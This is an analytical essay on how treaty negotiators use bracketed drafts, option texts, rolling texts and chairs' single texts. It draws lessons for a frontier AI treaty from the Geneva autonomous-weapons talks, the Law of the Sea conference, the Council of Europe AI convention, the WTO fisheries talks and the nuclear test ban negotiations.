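The best argument for brackets is that states write the text themselves. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept rules on frontier AI written by others, and a government that has argued over each word can defend the result at home. Brackets also show officials outside the room where delegations disagree. A ministry that sees brackets around "developed or" in an incident clause knows which instructions to send. Finally, brackets let a government spend a year discussing how to word a cap on training without accepting that there should be one, which may be the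 only way the United States would discuss a cap.

The main drawback is that brackets are much easier to add than to remove. A delegate can add one in ten seconds, but removing it takes ten minutes by the estimate above and requires everyone's agreement. A government that wants the talks to fail can therefore ask for a few more brackets each day without openly opposing anything. Other governments bracket clauses they don't mind so that they can later trade the brackets' removal for concessions. Other delegations can rarely prove that this is happening, because a bracket added as a bargaining chip looks the same in the draft as one that marks a sincere objection.

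A chair can limit the damage by putting the sponsor's name on each bracket, dropping any bracket that no second delegation supports within a day, and setting a date after which delegations can only delete or merge text. Where one state can block the result, a determined government can still ignore these rules, but the other delegations will know which government is doing it.

### Drafts that set options side by side

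A chair can also write two or three complete versions of a disputed clause and let delegations choose, rather than choosing for them as in a chair's single text. Each version has one author, so it makes sense as a whole, unlike a bracketed draft.

COP31, the UN's annual climate conference, produced a draft of this kind in Antalya in 2026. The Straits Times' *First draft of COP31 deal signals tough negotiations to come* reports that the first draft of the deal appeared on 16 November and ran to 18 pages. It offered two wordings on fossil fuels, one repeating the 2023 formula about "transitioning away" from them and a more ambitious one about a "phase out". Negotiators could also leave both out.

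Chris Bowen, the Australian minister leading the negotiations, acknowledged that some countries had already rejected clauses in the draft. He included them because a text limited to what everyone accepted would have been very short so early in the talks. Cosima Cassel of the think tank E3G described the approach as putting everything in and letting the parties fight over the trade-offs.

This keeps the choice manageable. Delegations had three outcomes to compare on fossil fuels, against 49 for the invented training clause. But the structure makes omission more likely. If the ambitious countries block the weak wording and the oil exporters block the strong wording, only "no text" remains, even if it was hardly anyone's first choice. Roughly this happened a year earlier at COP30 in Belém, where an early draft set out options on moving away from fossil fuels, including "no text", and the final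 decision didn't mention fossil fuels.

A chair who offers alternative options for clauses in a frontier AI treaty should leave "no text" off the list for any clause the treaty needs. For instance, the options could be to ban training above a set threshold, audit it or require notice of it. A government that wants none of these can still object, but it has to propose deleting the clause.

### The rolling text on autonomous weapons

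The longest-running work by governments on a rolling text about AI is in the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks don't cover frontier model training. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and to leave its legal nature open, so the group was preparing material for a possible treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told delegates that he had proposed a rolling text in 2024 that combined states' proposals and positions (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three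 years and many informal consultations.

Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, explains that the chair divided the text into "boxes", each covering one part of a possible instrument. Delegations could therefore rework one box without reopening the rest. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists new versions of individual boxes on consecutive days in March and again in September 2025. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), writing for a larger group of states, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

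The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) opens by making consensus on any part depend on consensus on the whole. In December 2025 any party could therefore still reopen any line, bracketed or not, which mattered far more than the number of brackets. The draft looked nearly finished by then, with five sections and only one pair of square brackets, around an introductory phrase that limits the definition to the purposes of the text.

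### The last week of the expert group

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a first-hand account by a Korean observer, reports that In den Bosch opened the session by telling delegates they had thirty hours left, the equivalent of ten three-hour formal meetings.

On Thursday morning In den Bosch circulated a revised draft report and explained the changes, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript. He had deleted a paragraph restraining states from manufacturing or transferring weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, because delegations couldn't agree on "[shall]" or "[should]". Some rejected "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium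 regretted the deletion but didn't block the draft over it.

In den Bosch also set aside the paragraphs on human control for an informal meeting that evening, because many delegations regarded them as a package. Most first reactions were favorable. South Korea's delegate thought the group had reached its goal, and Canada and France could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a possible "landing zone" but warned that further deletions would endanger the whole. The Russian delegate considered it a step in the right direction that needed fine-tuning. The American delegate said the remaining work, on how the text stated the law, was mainly technical.

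Despite those polite speeches, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on Friday, citing diplomats, that a majority supported the draft but the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States had also formally approached at least six countries for support. It wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty.

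UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists no formal session for Friday morning. Delegations from the treaty's parties met behind closed doors for most of the day and until 3 a.m. on Saturday, while campaigners and researchers waited in the corridors for news, OhmyNews reports. In den Bosch "stopped the clock" during a short formal session between the closed talks, a diplomatic fiction that keeps a meeting officially on its last day. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 states had reached consensus, before anyone had published what they had agreed.

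Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what was dropped from the final report and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The table combines this list with material from the December text, the chair's explanation and OhmyNews.

| Wording | In the December 2025 text? | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons | Yes, with "shall" | Removed by the chair on Thursday |
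| "due regard for ethical considerations" | Yes | Removed |
| Rules apply to design and development as well as use | Yes | References to design and development removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | No; in a later draft | Removed |
| Human "judgement and control" | Yes | Reversed to "control and human judgment" |

Of these terms, predictability and reliability were the least secure. Both words are absent from the December text, so the chair must have added or restored them in 2026. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, had just described adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control. On Thursday In den Bosch defended a paragraph containing terms that some delegations did not recognise as agreed legal language, and had added an explanation of what they meant. The disputed terms were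 probably predictability and reliability, which were gone from the text two days later. A drafter of frontier AI rules would want much the same words for model testing, and can expect the objection that they have no settled legal meaning. A measurable test in an annex would be harder to reject on that ground.

Reversing "judgement and control" changed the meaning. Egypt's delegate argued that with control first, a state could claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted to keep judgement first, while Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the United States in putting control first. The United States' side prevailed, but Ireland and Norway secured a sentence requiring people, however they exercise control, to judge which measures the law demands and to carry them out. That sentence was probably a concession for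 the reversal, but without brackets or a table of sources, a later reader of the report could not tell that the two changes were connected.

The parties also argued over whether the definition should exclude weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". OhmyNews thinks the first version, which was kept, could let a machine choose its own victims from a general profile, such as people in khaki carrying long objects. But according to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record on Friday that the phrase means targets the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, and that the definition still covers a weapon that selects from a broader class. The loophole is therefore narrower than OhmyNews fears, as long as later drafters honour that statement.

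He also stated for the record that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, and that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose. Statements like these can save an agreement when delegations can't change the text. They are weaker than the text, because any government can make one. Türkiye declared in the same session that "must" in the report only described duties that states already had.

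### The November review conference

The expert group had left the decision on a treaty to the CCW's review conference in November. By then, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. That is a majority of the 128 parties, but a two-thirds majority would take 86 if all of them voted, so the need for consensus may not have been the only obstacle.

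*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted in October. An expert group open to all parties would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. By the arithmetic above, 25 days is enough to resolve 900 brackets. The group would have started from the September elements, which had few brackets left, so the timetable was tight but plausible. The proposal depended on whether the conference would accept the verb "negotiate".

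Russia's delegate had already told the preparatory meeting in September that Moscow saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the group's text at the last minute and warned that another mandate to deliberate would resolve nothing.

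*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the conference's final two nights. Løvold wants a treaty and relies partly on people who were in closed meetings, but other reports agree on the result.

| Time | Action | Intended product |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | [negotiate] [consider and formulate] | [protocol] [instrument or instruments] |
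| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Under discussion | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" | An instrument |

The bracketed alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the wording of the group's 2023 mandate. Choosing it would have meant another round of the work the group had just finished. A chair who recognises old mandate language in a bracket should point it out, because a newcomer may mistake it for a compromise.

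In the end the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. InfoCom, a Greek outlet, quotes a diplomat from a pro-treaty country who found the outcome disappointing but thought it could have been much worse. Nakamitsu is right that a binding treaty is still possible, but either Russia or the United States can still block it.

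The majority handled its concessions badly. Over one night it gave up the protocol, then the presumption of a protocol, then the prohibitions, and finally the verb "negotiate". Løvold reports no offer from Russia in return for any of them. Because the brackets enclosed single words, Russia could object to each in turn and wait for the next version. The sponsors would have done better to offer one package, such as keeping "negotiate" in exchange for leaving the legal form open, and refuse to discuss its parts separately.

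Even that might have failed, because Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and no redrafting in Geneva could change that. The sponsors of an AI mandate should ask well before the last day which words each delegation has authority to accept. If a delegation can't accept the main verb, the sponsors need to persuade its foreign minister, since trying synonyms in the room won't solve the problem.

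## Negotiating from a chair's single text

Delegations that negotiate from a chair's single text decide on the whole agreement once, at the end, so they can avoid weakening it word by word as delegations did in the Geneva weapons talks.

### The procedure

The chair starts by meeting each delegation separately and asking about its interests, meaning the reasons behind its demands. A government that wants ninety days' notice of a training run may need time to secure its hospital networks, or it may want to know what foreign companies are building. These reasons call for different clauses, and the chair can't tell from the demand alone which one to write.

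The chair then writes a complete draft without brackets and gives it to everyone, on the understanding that it commits nobody, including the chair. Delegations respond by explaining what would go wrong for them if the text became law, rather than by proposing their own wording. For example, a delegation would say that its agency can't find testers in thirty days, instead of asking for ninety. The chair might then keep the thirty-day limit and have the Secretariat lend testers. Delegations can criticise freely because they concede nothing by doing so.

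The chair keeps revising the text and asking again until any further change that helped one side would hurt another. The chair then asks each government to accept or reject the whole text. Each government compares the text with having no agreement, rather than with the treaty it would have written itself. It also makes one large concession at the end, when it can see what it gets in return, instead of hundreds of small ones that look like losses at home.

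The final question works only if delegations believe that no other draft will follow. The "final" draft of the UN's AI resolution was not the last, so the next UN chair to announce a final text on AI may have trouble convincing delegations that it is final.

### Camp David and the Law of the Sea

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, devised this procedure, known as the one-text method. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* traces it from Fisher's writings to its most famous use, in September 1978. US President Jimmy Carter had invited Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Within days Sadat and Begin had stopped speaking to each other, and Carter carried proposals between them, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives. According to The Cairo Review's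 *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September*, controlling the single text let Carter lock in gains and gradually narrow the disagreements. In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and William Ury count about 23 drafts in thirteen days.

Camp David is weak evidence for how the method would work at a UN conference. Carter had only two parties to satisfy and could offer both American aid. Simmons recommends the method as a prominent tool for mediators, but relies partly on interviews with Fisher's colleagues. One colleague, in the Harvard Law Review tribute *Roger Fisher* (2013), credits Fisher's advice with helping the Camp David talks but suspects that most of his attempts to make a difference failed. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, but the talks on Palestinian self-government, which the Camp David accords also called for, failed. The Palestinians had no delegation at Camp David. A text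 that the United States and China settled between themselves would have the same weakness wherever it imposed duties on other countries.

Three years before Camp David, the UN used single texts in a negotiation among about 140 states. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea was writing rules for nearly every use of the oceans, and Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes six weeks of deadlock in the spring of 1975. The conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, first suggested negotiating in regional groups, but delegations refused. *Informal Single Negotiating Text*, a law journal's account of the session, reports that they accepted his next suggestion, to have the chairmen of the three main committees each prepare a single text.

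Amerasinghe made the single text easy for governments to accept. In his note at the front of the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), he called it "a procedural device" and only a basis for negotiation. It did not prejudice any delegation's position, earlier proposals kept their status, and delegations could still submit amendments or new proposals. A government could therefore negotiate from the chairmen's texts instead of its own draft without formally withdrawing that draft.

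According to the United Nations' *Provisional Summary Record of the Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting*, the plan discussed at the previous plenary meeting was to have the texts ready within the week and spend the next two weeks negotiating from them. The texts came out on 7 May, just before the session closed, and delegates took them home instead.

The chairman responsible for seabed mining made large choices in his part of the text. He gave a new international authority the job of mining the deep seabed directly, which developing countries wanted and American mining companies did not. He put the authority's seat in Jamaica, where it still is. But he left the maximum size of the first ten mining sites blank. A chair of AI talks could likewise write the duty in full and leave the training threshold blank while engineers work on the number.

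Because three chairmen were writing separate texts, delegations could not easily trade a loss on mining for a gain on navigation. In June 1977 the conference asked Amerasinghe and the three chairmen to work as a team and merge everything into one composite text, according to the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10*. States adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted no, largely because of the rules on seabed mining. A frontier AI conference that gave training and deployment to separate committees would face the same difficulty, because developers' home states would have to recover on deployment what they lost on training.

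### A package of three clauses

Suppose an AI treaty has three clauses. The first requires developers to give notice of large training runs. The second commits all parties to common standards, so that a model approved in one country can be sold in the others. The third allows outside experts to test models before release. The table shows invented scores for two groups of states under every combination of these clauses, with zero meaning no treaty.

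| Clauses in the treaty | States hosting developers | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | −2 | +4 |
| Common standards | +5 | −2 |
| Outside testing | −1 | +2 |
| Notice and testing | −3 | +6 |
| Standards and testing | +4 | 0 |
| Notice and standards | +3 | +2 |
| All three | +2 | +4 |

Notice leaves the host states 2 points worse off because it could expose their companies' plans. Common standards gain them 5 points by replacing dozens of national approvals, but the other states lose 2 because they can no longer set stricter tests. If delegations took the clauses one at a time, as they do when clearing brackets, one side or the other would reject each clause and neither would gain anything. All three together leave the host states 2 points better off and the other states 4.

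The chair could also drop outside testing. The hosts would then get 3 and the others 2, so both sides would still gain from signing. Neither package is better for everyone, and a chair who proposes only one of them decides which side gets more.

Adding up the points favours the full package by 6 to 5, but a chair can't know that a point means as much to one side as to the other. If each of the hosts' points counted double, the two packages would tie at 8. If each counted triple, the package without outside testing would win by 11 to 10. The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the two sides' gains instead. The full package then scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the one without testing scores 3 × 2 = 6. Doubling one side's points doubles both products, so the ranking doesn't change. A chair could use Nash's rule to defend keeping outside testing, if governments reported their gains honestly.

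### What the chair knows and controls

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why governments give a chair this much influence. A government that admits what it could accept invites the others to demand exactly that, so governments hide or exaggerate their preferences. Talks can then fail even though an agreement acceptable to everyone exists. Governments can avoid this by telling the chair in confidence what they could accept and letting the chair write a single text. In a passage Tallberg quotes from *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), the Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa similarly argues that parties to many disputes could find joint gains if they would "yield up enough sovereignty" to let a mediator help them.

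In return for that help, the chair gains two advantages over every delegation: private information about how far each government will go, and control of procedure. The chair can decide who speaks, what the meeting discusses, and whether delegations work from competing proposals or from one text. Tallberg expects chairs to use both advantages for themselves as well as for the group. In his model, the chair first moves the parties to an efficient agreement, one that nobody can improve for some parties without making it worse for others. The chair then picks the available efficient agreement closest to its own preference.

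In the example, a chair from a country with large AI companies would tend to drop outside testing, while a chair from an importing country would tend to keep it. Either chair could truthfully say that both sides gained. Delegations would struggle to prove bias, because only the chair would know what both sides had been ready to accept.

Tallberg argues that consensus limits this power because the chair has to satisfy everyone, which leaves fewer possible agreements. Under majority voting, if the other states outnumbered the hosts, the chair could propose notice and testing without common standards. The majority would get 6, its best result, and the hosts would lose 3. A two-thirds fallback like the one in the cybercrime talks therefore strengthens the chair of AI talks as well as the majority. But the hosts could refuse to join, and then notice of training would be worth little to anyone.

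Tallberg also describes a rival view from sociology, in which chairs mostly stay neutral because people expect them to, and lose influence once delegations see them taking sides. The evidence supports his own theory at least in the European Union, where the presidency of the Council rotates among governments. Tallberg (2009) found that governments used the presidency both to make negotiations more efficient and to shift the gains in their own favor. But EU governments can tolerate some bias because each expects a turn as chair, and governments at a one-off treaty conference can't expect that.

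Where states elect the chair, Tallberg suggests choosing someone from a country with moderate or weak preferences, or appointing co-chairs who can watch each other. For frontier AI, that suggests a chair from a country that hosts no leading developer and hasn't campaigned for a ban on large training runs. Alternatively, one co-chair could come from a host state and the other from an importing state, and they would have to agree on whether to keep outside testing in the text.

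### Simulating a hundred linked clauses

In a real treaty, the value of each clause depends on the others, whereas the package example treats it as fixed. Notice of a training run, for instance, is worth more to an importing state if outsiders can later test the model. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated single-text bargaining over interdependent clauses, using a procedure they credit to Raiffa.

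They had two computer agents negotiate a contract of 100 clauses, each either in or out, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different contracts. An agent's score for a contract was

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

where Sᵢ is 1 if clause *i* is in the contract and 0 if it is out, and Hᵢⱼ is a random number between −1 and +1 for the value of having clauses *i* and *j* together. A mediator proposed a random contract, and both agents voted on it. If both accepted, the mediator changed one clause at random and asked again. If either refused, the mediator went back to the last contract both had accepted and tried a different change.

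Some agents were stubborn and accepted a contract only if it was better for them than the last agreed one. Others were flexible and sometimes accepted a loss early on, with probability e^(−ΔU/T), where ΔU is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" that falls as the talks proceed. A flexible agent would accept a loss of 2 61% of the time at a temperature of 4, but only 14% of the time at a temperature of 1. In the table, 1.00 is the best possible joint score in the second column and the best score that agent could get for itself in the last column.

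| Agents | Joint score | Each agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both stubborn | 0.86 | 0.73 and 0.74 |
| One stubborn, one flexible | 0.86 | Stubborn 0.99, flexible 0.51 |
| Both flexible | 0.98 | 0.84 each |

Two flexible agents do much better than two stubborn ones, because some good contracts can be reached only through worse ones. But each agent does better by being stubborn, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma and both end up with about 0.73 when they could have had 0.84. Copying the other side's behaviour didn't solve this, because the agents needed several hundred proposals to tell a stubborn opponent from a flexible one. By the hundredth proposal, they had already settled 40 to 60% of the final value.

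Klein and colleagues then made the mediator flexible instead of the agents, so it sometimes built on a contract that one or both agents had rejected. The agents could stay stubborn, but had to mark each vote as strong or weak, and a strong yes from one could override a weak no from the other. The joint score rose to about 0.99 when both agents voted honestly.

An agent that called all its votes strong did better than an honest one. The host states in the package example could also gain by exaggerating. Suppose they tell the chair that they would lose 4 points from outside testing, when they would really lose 1. The full package now appears to leave them at −1, so the chair drops testing, and the hosts get 3 instead of 2. If the other states also exaggerate, claiming they would lose 5 points from common standards instead of 2, every combination in the table appears to leave one side worse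 off than no treaty. The chair would report that no agreement was possible, even though both sides would gain from two of the packages.

In the simulation, the mediator successfully handled exaggeration by keeping a running balance of wins. An agent scored a win whenever the mediator accepted a contract over the other agent's objection, and the mediator never let either agent get more than three wins ahead. Limiting the number of strong votes didn't work, because a low limit discarded too much information and a high one let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end.

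| Votes | Scores without the balance | Scores with the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.84 each | 0.84 each |
| One exaggerates | Exaggerator 0.93, honest agent 0.66 | Exaggerator 0.78, honest agent 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 each | 0.79 each |

With the balance in place, an agent did better by being honest, whatever the other agent did, because exaggerating used up its wins on clauses that mattered little to it. A chair could keep a similar record of whose objections each revision overrode and show it to delegations that complained of bias.

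These results come from simulations of two agents with random preferences and clauses linked only in pairs. The flexible agents needed about 800 proposals to reach agreement, while the AI resolution went through six drafts. A human chair therefore has to choose each change far more carefully than the simulated chair did, which makes the private meetings beforehand more important.

*Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) adapts the same kind of mediator to assigning Wi-Fi channels. When time runs out, the last proposal that every agent accepted becomes the final agreement. Treaty talks usually have no such fallback, because no part is agreed until the whole text is. The mandate for negotiating an AI agreement could provide that, if the deadline passes, the last text without objections becomes voluntary guidelines, but a government that preferred guidelines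 could then stall to get them.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how human delegations negotiate from a chair's drafts. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, an earlier committee had written a paper of possible elements in December 2021, and a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. Its chair, Swiss official Thomas Schneider, prepared a revised zero draft with the secretariat, and the committee decided to publish it in February 2023.

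Delegations finished their first reading that June. *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the draft's chapters, including one on the use of AI by public authorities and another on its use in providing goods, facilities and services. The scope was still in dispute. The EU wanted the convention to apply to AI systems whether public bodies or private companies developed and used them.

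Schneider's next text was the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued in July. Delegations had provisionally agreed to some of its provisions. The others were the chair's own proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed. An asterisk marked each of the chair's proposals, and 22 of the first 25 articles had one in the heading.

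The separate chapters on public authorities and on services were gone. The new scope article covered AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and did not mention who operated them. This was close to what the EU wanted. Without the asterisk, a delegation could have mistaken the article for the outcome of the first reading.

The draft also kept some brackets, mostly in the preamble, where delegations could choose among options A, B and C on data protection. The brackets in the preamble reflected arguments delegations had already had. The committee hadn't discussed most of the unbracketed articles at all, so the lack of brackets didn't mean that delegations had agreed on the wording.

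Several of the chair's proposals changed later. His definition of AI covered any "algorithmic system" that used statistical or other mathematical techniques to produce content or to assist or replace human decisions, whereas the final convention defines AI by its ability to infer outputs from inputs. The July draft would also have required each party to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on uses incompatible with human rights, but the final text only requires each party to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban. Strong clauses in a chair's early draft may therefore be weakened before the final text is agreed.

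The hardest dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain wanted to limit it to public bodies, while the European Commission insisted on including companies, according to *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (Lamont, 2024). The Americans, Canadians and Japanese had no vote, but the member states wanted them to join. Delegations did part of the remaining work in an informal drafting group that excluded civil society observers. Lamont, relying on initial reports before the final text was public, described the compromise as letting states "pick and choose" whether to apply the treaty to companies.

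The adopted convention is somewhat stricter than that. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from all other companies, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Both sides could call this a success, since the convention covers companies and no government has to regulate them the way the EU does.

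The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. CAIDP, an advocacy group that had followed the talks, reports in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* that the Assembly urged member states, when ratifying the convention, to apply all of it to companies. The United States signed the convention when it opened in September 2024, but Lamont had already doubted that the Senate would ratify it. If he is right, the Europeans made concessions to secure American membership but obtained only a signature.

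The same compromise would not work in a frontier AI treaty, because private companies train most of the models it would cover. If a party could replace the duty to give notice of training with "other appropriate measures", the Secretariat might never learn of the largest runs. A chair could instead narrow the choice, letting each party use a law, a licence or a contract with the developer, as long as the notice arrived on time.

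### The WTO's invisible brackets

Santiago Wills, Colombia's ambassador to the World Trade Organization, took a different approach to showing what was agreed when he chaired talks on ending harmful fishing subsidies among 164 members who decide by consensus. When he issued a consolidated draft in June 2020, he asked delegations to treat every phrase as though it were in brackets (Kanth, 2020, *Rules Chair issues draft consolidated text on fisheries subsidies*). The draft also had many real brackets, some around proposals that members had not discussed thoroughly.

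Wills removed more of the clutter over time. In November, he told members that he had avoided a "Christmas tree", a text decorated with everybody's suggestions (Wills, 2020, *Excerpts from the speaking notes of the Chair*). He had narrowed some options, proposed wording for sections that had only placeholders, and corrected technical errors. He asked members to look for language they could live with, even if it wasn't their own.

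By May 2021 he had issued a nine-page text on his own responsibility and told members that the entire document was "effectively in square brackets", according to *Rules chair's latest fisheries text seen as "asymmetrical"* (Kanth, 2021). He said the same of the next revision in June, according to *Fisheries Talks Chair Presents Revised Text Ahead of July Ministerial* (2021) from IISD, a sustainable development research institute.

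Declaring the whole text bracketed lets delegations read a clean draft without conceding anything, but the draft no longer shows which passages are disputed, as individual brackets would. IISD (2022) warned in a slide presentation that the clean wording of the November 2021 text still contained areas of clear disagreement. An official in a capital who had not attended the talks could not have found those disagreements by reading the text.

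Wills collected some of that information privately. In May 2021 he asked each head of delegation to name up to three issues that were toughest for their country. This resembles the limit on strong votes that failed in the simulation, but Wills asked everyone at the same time, so nobody could save an objection for the last day. The chair of AI talks could do the same. A state with large developers, if limited to three issues, would have to decide whether it objected more to giving notice of training or to outside testing, and the chair would learn the state's priorities, which bracketed text doesn't show.

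In June 2022 ministers adopted an agreement that left out the most disputed part, the rules on subsidies that lead to too many boats and too much fishing. Wills's successor was still drafting those rules in 2023.

### Bias, ownership and the replies

Wills's critics objected to his choices more than to his method. Unnamed envoys told Kanth in 2020 that Wills was acting like a "king maker", because he had used language from India's proposal and left out proposals from African, Caribbean and Pacific states and the least-developed countries. A year later they called his text "rigged" in favour of the countries that paid the largest subsidies. The text let governments keep subsidies if they could show that they managed their fish stocks sustainably, which rich countries could do more easily. It also gave poorer countries exemptions of two to seven years, although no developing country had suggested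 those periods. Kanth writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and quotes no defenders of the text. But Wills acknowledged leaving out two of the proposals.

A chair often has to choose a number nobody proposed, because a compromise usually lies between the proposals. Delegations can fairly complain that they can't see how the chair chose it. Wills responded to this complaint with an explanatory note that ran to 26 pages, according to WITA, a Washington trade association, or nearly three pages for each page of text. Kanth (2023), in *Trade*, reports that Wills's successor, Einar Gunnarsson of Iceland, also issued a note with his draft. Such a note lets delegations dispute the chair's reasons without guessing at motives. But it can't reveal what other governments said in confidence, so it only partly solves Tallberg's problem.

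Defenders of single texts also point out that any state can reject the text under consensus. This protects a state from an agreement that would leave it worse off than no agreement, but not from getting a small share of the gains. In the package example, the other states would sign for 2 points without learning that the hosts would have accepted a deal that gave the other states 4. Co-chairs from both groups, or a record of whose objections the chair overrode in each draft, would protect them better.

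The objection about ownership is harder to answer for AI. The United States and China are unlikely to accept rules they didn't help write, and delegations have sometimes rejected a chair's text outright, so an unrequested draft from a UN chair could fail before delegations considered its contents. At the Law of the Sea conference, delegations themselves asked for the single texts and kept the right to amend them. In the Council of Europe talks, the chair's consolidated draft came after a full first reading, and the asterisks showed which parts were his.

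The chair of a frontier AI negotiation should therefore hold a first reading with brackets, even if it is slow, and wait until delegations are tired enough of the brackets to ask for a single text. The request should come from the whole conference, with the United States and China present, and should preserve delegations' right to criticise every clause. The chair can then leave out a proposal that a government cares about, as long as the accompanying note explains why.

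## Which kind of text has led to agreement

In at least four major treaty negotiations since the 1990s, a chair's text has replaced a bracketed draft. Governments adopted the texts on nuclear tests and an international criminal court, but not those on biological weapons and plastic pollution. In every case, at least one state critical to the treaty either objected or stayed out. A chair of frontier AI talks can therefore judge these precedents by whether states adopted the text and whether the most important states joined.

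### The nuclear test ban

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, the draft filled 95 pages and contained more than a thousand pairs of brackets in September 1994. The institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) counts 1,200 brackets in January 1996, so sixteen more months of talks had not reduced the number. The UN General Assembly wanted a treaty ready for signature by the start of its next session, in September 1996.

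Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador, took over as chair that January. In February, Iran and Australia each proposed a clean model treaty, without brackets. China and India objected to them, but most states welcomed the idea, so Ramaker learned how delegations would react to a clean text before proposing his own.

On 28 March he circulated an outline with a preamble and 17 articles. On the hardest questions, such as exactly what the treaty would ban, he included both the bracketed text and an unbracketed wording that had wide support. He moved four articles containing Chinese proposals to the end, still in brackets. This signalled that most states wanted them removed, but left it to China to withdraw them. Delegations then had a six-week break to study the outline.

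The complete draft followed on 28 May. It ran to 88 pages, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Draft comprehensive nuclear test-ban treaty* (1996). India, Pakistan, Russia and China had protested when Ramaker announced it six days earlier, but nobody called it premature once it was out. Some delegations found it too Western, while the United States and Britain thought its verification rules favoured the non-aligned countries too much. India complained that Ramaker had used none of its proposals. The conference never formally replaced the rolling text, but from then on delegations worked from his draft, and about 15 states did most of the remaining bargaining.

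Ramaker's draft left two large disputes unresolved. China wanted to make it harder for the treaty's executive council to order an inspection, while the United States wanted a simple majority to be enough. They settled on requiring votes from 30 of the council's 51 members. The other dispute was over when the treaty would take effect. Britain, China and Russia insisted on waiting until the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan had all joined. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced on 20 June that India would not sign, but indicated that it would let the others go ahead unless the treaty made India's membership a condition. Ramaker proposed a more flexible clause that day, but Britain and Russia rejected it. His next draft, on 28 June, listed 44 states that had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, including India.

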